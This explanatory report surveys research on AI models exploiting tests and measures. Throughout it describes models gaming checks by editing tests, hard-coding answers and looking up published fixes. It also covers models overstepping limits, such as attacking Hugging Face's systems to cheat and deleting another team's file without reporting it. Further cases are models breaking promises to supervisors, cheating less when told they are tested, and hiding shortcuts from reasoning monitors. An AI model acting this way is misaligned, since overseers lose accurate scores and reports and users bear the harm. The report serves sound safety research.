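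Adding visible tests for combinations of features narrowed the gap for the database from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points for the compiler. The researchers suggest that better tests help when an agent can do the work but does not know it is needed. When the work is too hard for the agent, extra tests may give it more to exploit.

### Problems with no honest solution

In the bottom row of the first table, *s* is zero and every pass is an exploit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such cases by altering the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the tasks' written descriptions. For instance, a test might require a prime-checking function to reject 7. The models were told to follow the description and to stop if a test was wrong, so any model whose program passed had disobeyed its instructions.

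OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the impossible tasks adapted from SWE-bench, which involve fixing bugs in large software projects. It passed only 2.9 per cent of those adapted from LiveCodeBench, which involve writing a single function. Since both sets were impossible, a difference in *s* cannot explain the gap. The larger projects may have offered more ways to pass, but the models also had more tools when working on them. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote objects that counted as equal to anything a test compared them with.

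The rates depended heavily on what the models could do instead. On one set of LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92 per cent when the prompt encouraged it to pass all the tests, but 1 per cent when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty ones. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, an option to ask for human help cut its rate from 54 to 9 per cent. The value of *e* for an impossible task is therefore not fixed, and a model may seldom use exploits if it can admit failure.

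Impossible tasks are also an unusual kind of hard problem. A contradictory test is visible evidence of a mistake, and a programmer who corrects it may be doing something useful. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) make this objection in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, most of which have honest solutions, along with files containing the tests and answers.

Nine of these problems had faulty tests. For one, many pairs of numbers were correct answers, but the test accepted only 20250126 and 1. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, wrote expected answers into its program on four of the nine faulty problems but on only about one of the other 145. Anthropic's Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference is large and fits the idea that models use exploits when legitimate solutions fail the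 tests.

Rogero argues that models may also cheat more severely when they are stuck or when developers block the easier routes. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

### When exploits get harder too

The assumption about *e* fails when an exploit depends on the same skill as the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports such a case. It took small models that had learned to exploit a different task and tested them on HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming problems, and on harder problems from LeetCode. It measured exploits as a share of the programs that passed the visible tests, or *e*/(*e* + *s*). Every model had a lower share on the harder problems, where the highest was 14 per cent. The paper attributes this to the exploits also being harder to carry out.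 The two sets differ in more than difficulty, but the result contradicts any general rule that harder problems have a larger share of exploits.

A similar effect may explain why easy programming problems had one of the highest exploit rates of the eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). The researchers gave models easy and hard problems, each with one incorrect test, and counted an exploit when a program passed every test. To exploit a hard problem, a model still had to pass all the correct tests, which usually means solving most of the problem.

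Some attempted exploits fail. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that 60 of 700 inspected answers to competitive programming problems contained an exploit, usually memorised answers to the sample questions. Of these 60, 59 failed the hidden tests, and the one that passed also contained a correct general method. Exploits therefore made up less than 0.2 per cent of the 566 answers that passed. Only successful exploits count towards *e* in the formula. A study that counts attempts can find many exploits even where they have not inflated the scores.

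Difficulty should therefore matter most when the exploit is separate from the task, as with an answer file that a model can open without understanding the question. The exploit must also be easy enough to find. When Roth and colleagues hid the solution file more deeply, models used it less.

### Reasoning training

Many recent models have been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models from before and after such training. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10 per cent would rise to between 13 and 27 per cent.

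The increase averaged 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others, which included a customer-service agent that could avoid asking angry customers for a rating. This fits the idea that models learn exploits, or habits that lead to them, from the kinds of problem they train on. But the untrained models struggled to make progress in some of the more complicated settings, which gave them fewer chances to use exploits, so part of the increase may reflect the trained models' greater ability.

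Thaman found a much larger difference between two DeepSeek models with the same initial training. V3, which mainly learned from examples, used exploits in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement, used them in 13.9 per cent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared V3 with a different descendant, R1, and found an increase of only 56 per cent. Exploits increased in both comparisons, but the size of the increase evidently depends on the model and the tasks. The models in such pairs can also differ in other parts of their training.

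Giving a trained model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models used exploits more often at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploits. Reasoning may help a model find exploits, but it may also help the model identify them as unwanted.

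### More capable models

A more capable model can solve more problems honestly, but it can also find and carry out more exploits. Early evidence suggested that the second effect would often outweigh the first, as it did in five of the nine simulated cases that Pan and colleagues built in 2022. However, those agents were small and had no information about what their designers wanted, and more recent studies of coding models have produced conflicting results.

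Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 article from the coding company Cursor, describes 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a widely used benchmark of real bugs from public software projects. An AI auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had looked up the published fix instead of working one out. When Cursor removed the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

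If the model could have solved none of the bugs whose fixes it looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32 per cent. Apparently it could have fixed most of them without help, and looked up the answers because that was easier. A high share of exploits therefore does not prove that the problems were too hard, and it can exaggerate how much a score overstates a model's ability.

For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the same restrictions lowered the score by less than one point. OpenAI's GPT models showed no comparable increase from older to newer versions. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest drop, 20.7 points, and started with a lower score than Opus 4.8 Max.

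| Study | What it measured | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* | Passes on impossible tasks | Usually more exploits, but newer Claude models had fewer than an older one |
| Jain | Points lost without access to published fixes | Larger losses for newer Claude models, but no such trend for GPT models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Smaller gaps |
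| Gabor and colleagues | Exploits on a fixed set of problems | Fewer exploits among Anthropic's reasoning models |

The studies measured different things, which probably explains part of the disagreement. On impossible tasks, *s* is zero for every model, so greater ability can only help with exploits. The gap in Zhao and colleagues' study also includes honest failures to make the parts of a large program work together, and models that are better at programming fail this way less often. Developers also train against exploits to different degrees, so comparisons between companies' models mix the effects of ability and training.

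Gabor and colleagues also point out that a fixed set of problems gets easier as models improve, so exploits may become rarer there because models can solve the problems without them. They could not rule out that exploits had merely moved to harder tasks. For example, if a model uses an exploit on half of the problems it cannot solve, and it fails to solve 40 per cent of a set, it uses exploits on 20 per cent of the set. If a better version fails to solve only 10 per cent, the rate drops to 5 per cent, although the model is just as likely to use an exploit when it gets stuck.

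People also tend to give better models harder work. Suppose a model solves 10 per cent of a set of problems honestly and exploits 2 per cent, so exploits make up 17 per cent of its successes. A better model might solve 60 per cent honestly and exploit 4 per cent, which lowers the share to 6 per cent. If its developers then give it harder problems, of which it solves only 10 per cent honestly and still exploits 4 per cent, the share rises to 29 per cent. A developer who tested both models only on the original problems would expect the better one to be more trustworthy.

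## Unfamiliar problems and measures without a track record

Difficulty makes honest solutions rarer, while novelty removes the evidence that a high score means success. Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi makes it harder to solve, but the same simple check still reliably shows whether a player has finished. A radiologist who changes hospitals faces a new problem, because the scans come from different machines and patients, but pneumonia may be no harder to spot. Many research problems are both hard and new, which makes the two effects difficult to separate.

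### How people validate a measure

To validate a measure, people check whether the score agrees with the goal in cases where they can observe both. The developers of a quick blood test, for example, try it on patients whose diagnosis a biopsy has already settled. If the results match, doctors can use the blood test alone for later patients.

Suppose a measure has approved 300 solutions and all of them turned out to be good. If 1 per cent of its approvals were mistakes, there would be no mistakes in 300 approvals only about 5 per cent of the time, so the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent. With only 30 good solutions, the error rate could be almost 10 per cent by the same reasoning, and with no track record it could be anything.

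The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the earlier ones. Three hundred good translations of news reports are weak evidence that translations of poems will also be good. Strong selection can break this assumption even on a familiar problem, by picking out extreme cases (the extremal failure). On a new kind of problem, even an ordinary case may lie outside the range anyone has checked.

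Some checks don't depend on past cases. A computer can check the proof of a theorem unlike any before it, because the rules of logic are the same for every theorem. Measures that people trust because they have worked before, including most tests, ratings and forecasts, may fail on unfamiliar problems.

People who meet a new kind of problem often borrow a measure from an older one, and the scores may not show that the measure no longer tracks the goal. They can discover the mistake if they can observe the goal later, as doctors did with survival in the heart-drug trial. Otherwise, they may never learn which results were good.

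### A pneumonia detector in a new hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

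One network learned from scans taken at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It scored 0.931 on new scans from those two places but 0.815 on scans from Indiana University's hospitals.

About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH scans. Anyone who ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without looking for disease, would have scored 0.861. Networks could easily learn to do this, since the researchers found that a network could identify which of the two sources a scan came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. That ability did not help them rank patients within Indiana.

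To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each place. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on scans from Indiana as on new scans from the original two places. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one of the two, its score rose on scans from those places but not on scans from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital as a clue.

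The original test followed normal practice by using scans the network had never seen, but those scans came from the same two places as the training data. Performance fell significantly in three of the study's five comparisons, while networks trained at Mount Sinai alone or NIH alone did about as well on scans from Indiana as on scans from their own hospital. Without data from the new hospital, nobody could have known in advance which comparisons would show a drop.

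*AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests, but when hospitals used it on patients, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A prescription is a good sign of sepsis in old records, but it comes too late to be a useful warning.

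### When the reward is right but the learned aim is wrong

*Goal misgeneralisation* looks similar, but it occurs when an agent learns from a correct reward, behaves well throughout training, and then competently pursues a different goal in a new situation.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which had always earned the reward in training.

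The boat in CoastRunners got a high score for behaviour its designers didn't want. The CoinRun agent got no reward when it missed the coin, so the reward was still a correct measure in the new levels. Anyone who kept recording it would have seen the failure. A doctor in Indiana who relied on the pneumonia detector would have had no such signal, because the measure was the detector's output, which had become less reliable.

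Both cases arose because something irrelevant went along with success in the training data, and the system learned to rely on it. But someone watching the boat during training could see that the reward was faulty and change it. Watching the CoinRun agent during training would have revealed nothing, because the coin was always at the end of the level, so running to the end and running to the coin were the same behaviour.

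### Research proposals that experts can't agree on

Finding out which research ideas were worth pursuing is much harder than finding out which of a hospital's patients had pneumonia. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task *crisp* if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A *fuzzy* task has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are *hard to supervise*, meaning that people's judgement of the results is systematically flawed.

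*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. The models had to be compared with reliable human judgements, which were surprisingly hard to get. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each group of proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the pair they had not talked to.

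| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Taken together, the researchers' judgements predicted each other no better than chance (50 per cent), and discussion did not help overall. Only the judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident after a discussion were clearly better than chance, and these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

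Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from such strongly held judgements, keeping only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that experts would agree with the recorded preference 77 per cent of the time. Of the 19 AI models tested, the best, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60 per cent of the time, and the worst about 41 per cent.

Even the 60 per cent is weak evidence of skill. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached about 60 per cent somewhere between a third and a half of the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which makes pure luck less likely.

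The other 18 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5, scored within the range that guessing could produce. Their judgement of research may not have kept up with their other abilities, or 92 pairs with imperfect labels may be too few to detect a modest skill.

One reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. More time might well have produced better judgements, but it would not have shown which proposals were actually good, because nobody carried them out.

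The benchmark therefore measures how well a model predicts certain researchers' opinions. When given examples of earlier judgements, the models often looked for techniques that particular researchers liked, which could raise their scores even if they didn't understand the research. Agreement among experts would not remove this problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, although there was no good evidence for it.

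*TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research judgement, uses the rate at which a paper gathers citations instead of expert ratings. This rate at least reflects something that happened after the research was done. But papers can gather citations because their subject is fashionable, and a proposal nobody has carried out has no citations.

### Research with a score and research without one

The results are very different when experiments return a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems typical of work at leading AI companies. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 could match that standard with less than half the experimental computing, making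 it 2.3 times as efficient (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

TASTE tests judgement about which problem is worth working on, while TasteVal supplies the problem and a way to score the answer. A model could do well on TasteVal but poorly on TASTE. The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the score itself, because the two benchmarks test different skills and used different models. It does show that evidence from scored research can't simply replace evidence about other research.

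In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) object that forecasts of explosive AI progress often assume AI will automate AI research, while most of the supporting tests use tasks where success is easy to verify. They accept that progress on those tasks has been rapid, but see a "growing chasm" between performance on them and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

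If they are right, forecasters are repeating the mistake of the pneumonia detector's developers by applying a measure to a kind of work on which nobody has validated it. But the evidence for the chasm is also weak in one respect, because progress on open-ended work can only be assessed by human judgement, and the TASTE researchers' low agreement suggests that such judgements are noisy. A rejection that all the reviewers consider clear is more informative than a close decision, but some of the chasm may still be a difference in how well people can detect progress.

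### Automating research that is hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues consider these problems in a plan for making very powerful AI safe. Developers would use each generation of AI agents to research the safety of the next. At each step they would estimate the probability that the new agent is *scheming*, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate sabotage aside and argue that even agents that are not scheming could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment.

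They start from the fact that developers can't release a possibly dangerous system just to see whether it does serious harm. Developers have to use proxies instead, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker models. Somebody must then judge how much these results reveal about the real system, a fuzzy task that people may do badly.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to find than those in human research. One reason is optimisation pressure. Suppose a batch of research contains 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90 per cent, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 per cent. Fifty errors survive, and 45 of them are subtle. An agent trained on the reviewers' approval will therefore mostly learn to avoid obvious errors.

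AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Later, the agents' arguments may use concepts that no human reviewer can follow.

Combining the results can go wrong even if every study is sound. Suppose a developer initially puts the probability that a new agent is scheming at 50 per cent, and ten studies all give reassuring results. A safe agent would pass every study, and a scheming agent would have a 50 per cent chance of passing each one. If the developer treats the ten results as independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent.

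Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, which has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every study will be reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. After ten reassuring studies, the probability of scheming is therefore about 17 per cent, and another thousand based on the same theory would hardly change it. AI agents make this kind of mistake more likely, because copies of one model share the same training and can produce a lot of research quickly.

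Developers might train agents on a related task that people can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better tests. To check whether it does, they would need to grade the new designs, which they could not do in the first place, so the training task is another measure without a track record.

Anthropic's earlier study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, used a substitute for a problem people may one day have to solve, which is how to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. AI agents worked on training a strong model with help from a weaker one. They were scored on the share of the performance gap that a method closed, where 1 means doing as well as a model trained on correct answers. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Calculating this score requires correct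 answers, so nobody could compute it for questions that people can't yet answer.

Science has usually coped with poor individual judgement because later experiments exposed earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, since an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their argument is strongest for a system that could cause a catastrophe soon after release. With weaker systems, developers can observe failures and improve their tests. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, because automated researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods for evaluating research. Whether that is enough depends on how much those methods improve before developers need them for systems whose mistakes they can't correct.

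### Safety gains that carried over to new tests

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI agents can optimise safety measures and achieve real gains. In the study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery, invented facts and reward hacking.

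For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, a monitoring model checked its code, and the method was then used to train the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the test questions. They could see one another's methods and scores.

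The score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. (The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.) A method that achieved 60 per cent on each of three benchmarks would score 60 per cent, while one that achieved 90 per cent on two and nothing on the third would score zero, although the ordinary average is 60 per cent in both cases. A method that significantly harmed the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions was disqualified.

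The best methods achieved 26 per cent of the possible improvement for flattery and 96 per cent for reward hacking, with the other behaviours in between. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never been told about. The gains held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

They had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they needed another check. For this they used Petri, a program that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every behaviour and conversation length, including among the larger models.

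The methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten behaviours. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure partly reflects luck, as it was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

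The agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it reached 65 per cent of the possible improvement, close to the 72 per cent achieved by the version Anthropic released. This time the agents were optimising the Petri score itself, so the result is weaker evidence of a general improvement.

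The study is a counterexample to any claim that optimising imperfect safety measures must fail, but it tested failures that people already understood. Other researchers had already noticed and defined each kind of behaviour and built several tests for it, and Chen and colleagues validated each benchmark before using it. Even the hidden benchmark, which was new to the agents, measured one of these known failures. When the agents optimised only one benchmark for a behaviour, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that the variety of existing tests was essential.

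Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. If a failure first appears in a more capable model, there may be no benchmark for the agents to optimise. Some failures may emerge only over days of work, so each test for them would take far longer than the 30 minutes of training in this study. The benchmarks are also only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. Even benchmarks for familiar failures may be less well validated than they seem. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant shortcomings.

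Three case studies in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* suggest what can happen when the measures fit the question less well. AI agents did safety research at the organisation Arcadia Impact, where staff chose metrics to stand for the questions they cared about. The agents often misunderstood the spirit of the task, and sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read through them often got the wrong idea of what the agents had done.

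## How often current AI models exploit measures, and how far the counts can be trusted

Researchers have built benchmarks for familiar failures such as reward hacking, and the newest rates differ enormously between models. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. The test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheated. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

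| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a store of software files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The deletion increased the amount of free space, as requested, but that measure did not account for the other team's loss of the file.

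A rate like this is also a proxy, in this case for how often a model will exploit measures in the work people give it, so it can go wrong in the same ways as any other proxy.

Twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of that work. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate on such tasks could be nearly twice the measured rate or less than a third of it. The ranking near the top of the table is therefore uncertain, but the gap between 4 and 63 per cent is far too large to be chance.

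Repeating a scenario does not test a model in a new kind of situation. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, and so would a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A user whose work resembled that one scenario would see the first model cheat far more often than the second. If one kind of task in 25 always led a model to cheat, a random selection of 25 tasks would miss that kind 36 per cent of the time, and the model would score 0 per cent.

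Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Outsiders therefore can't check whether they would call the same behaviour cheating. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Who counts, and what they count

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, published a test of five models on cybersecurity tasks. A model had to find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers, by breaking into a simulated computer system. Hacking was allowed, but each task had rules about what the model could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it breaks these rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut.

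*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tried to cheat. In 475 runs per model, the rates were 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences among the three GPT models could easily be. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks that cheating also depends substantially on the details of each model's training.

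Comparing these rates with Gray Swan's does not show that cheating fell between July and December, because the tasks and models were different. AISI also counted attempts whether or not they worked. Its staff read transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating the abilities it reports, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has affected the published results.

How a model compares with others can depend on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did not stand out among the five models AISI tested, but when METR evaluated it before release, it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with one standard agent set-up.

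Nobody could read thousands of long transcripts closely, so AISI used a language model to read each model's reasoning and actions and flag cheating. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked how many known cases of cheating it missed. They treat the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss other cases.

The check on known cases also can't show how often the monitor misses kinds of exploit that nobody has thought of, because people had to recognise the known cases first. Unforeseen exploits are therefore a problem for people counting exploits as well as for task designers.

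Other evaluators use similar methods to count exploits. Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting them on their programming problems: hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a program that detected changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection very little. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool to search its past evaluation transcripts for cheating. Such a search could show, even years later, that a score people had relied on was too high.

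Asking the model is much less reliable. When AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was allowed, which may have been a real misunderstanding. Reading the models' written reasoning helps only partly, because they often did not discuss the cheating there, though sometimes they considered whether an action would be cheating and still took it.

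A judge also has to decide the ambiguous cases. Small changes in instructions can completely change the count. GPT-6 Astra, for example, stopped using the chess engine once Hoang defined "your own ability". A benchmark may record a misunderstanding as cheating if its instructions are vague, but unusually precise instructions may give a lower rate than users will see, because few people write instructions that carefully.

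### Whether models behave the same outside a test

A model's exploit rate could be misleading if the model behaves differently when it believes someone is testing it. Similarly, drivers' speeds near a speed camera are a poor guide to their speeds elsewhere, because drivers slow down near the camera.

In an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 used an exploit on one task 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when told that it was in a benchmark. If this happened generally, benchmarks that models recognise would greatly understate how often the models use exploits in ordinary work.

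One task is far too little evidence to justify multiplying Fable 5.2's score on the tracker by five. It is also unclear why the rate fell when the model was told that it was in a benchmark. That information suggests that someone is watching, and if this explains the fall, benchmark rates would understate the rate in ordinary use. But it may also have made clear that the score was supposed to reflect the model's own work, so a shortcut would defeat the purpose. In that case, some of the exploits came from an unclear task.

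Højmark and colleagues, who found that later training versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader, designed a more careful way to separate doing a task from pleasing whoever scores it. Both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

The researchers had a language model write thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. They then trained two copies of the same model on different sets. The first copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second learned the reverse. The first copy should be honest if it follows its developers, and the second if it follows the grader.

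The documents had to name two parties with opposite wishes. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others probably wanted the same thing, so a model that wrote code in the grader's favourite style might have been trying to please its users.

The researchers used training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the statement or might treat it as a test. In some transcripts, models given such a choice reasoned that they should side with the user because graders would reward it.

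In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool. It then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
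| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

The right-hand column shows how counts of exploits can mislead. An evaluator who tested both versions only in settings where the models believed that the grader rewarded honesty would have seen the rate of broken promises fall from 24 to 9 per cent. The later version would have looked much more honest, even though its rate more than doubled in the other setting.

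Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests and four stages of o3's training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted, or with an invented European law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of those alternatives, without the grader. This makes it less likely that later versions had merely become better at acting on what they read.

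To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a particular party, and tested whether the method could identify that party. It worked for the versions trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. For the version trained to please users, it gave slightly wrong answers in three of four tests when users disagreed with the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned towards the grader. The method also detected a difference in two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one choice of style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

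The o3 versions had not received safety training, so these figures do not describe the model OpenAI released. The figures also come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. For example, both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The growth of the gap is better evidence than any single rate, since both versions were trained on the same documents.

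### Penalising what the model writes down

Developers who find exploits in training can penalise them. But if the penalty depends on a monitor, the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward, and training can favour exploits that the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that works well early in training may therefore fail to detect reward hacking later.

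Google described an example in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

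Someone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a great improvement. The actual improvement depends on what the second pair of figures measures. If it is the share of all shortcuts that went unmentioned, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took before the penalty, it took about 54 afterwards, but the number it left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 20. The visible count would have missed that rise and overstated the improvement.

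This is Goodhart's law applied to the count. Mentions of shortcuts were a useful sign that the model was taking shortcuts as long as training didn't depend on those mentions. Once training penalised them, the model could improve its reward either by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer, and it apparently did at least the second.

The finding does not mean that every falling rate hides the same problem. A penalty based on what a model does, such as altering a test file, does not directly reward the model for staying silent about it. The penalty can still favour actions that the monitor misses, so developers need at least one count that is not used in training.

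### Agents in groups

Most benchmarks test one agent at a time, but companies increasingly have many agents working together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated.

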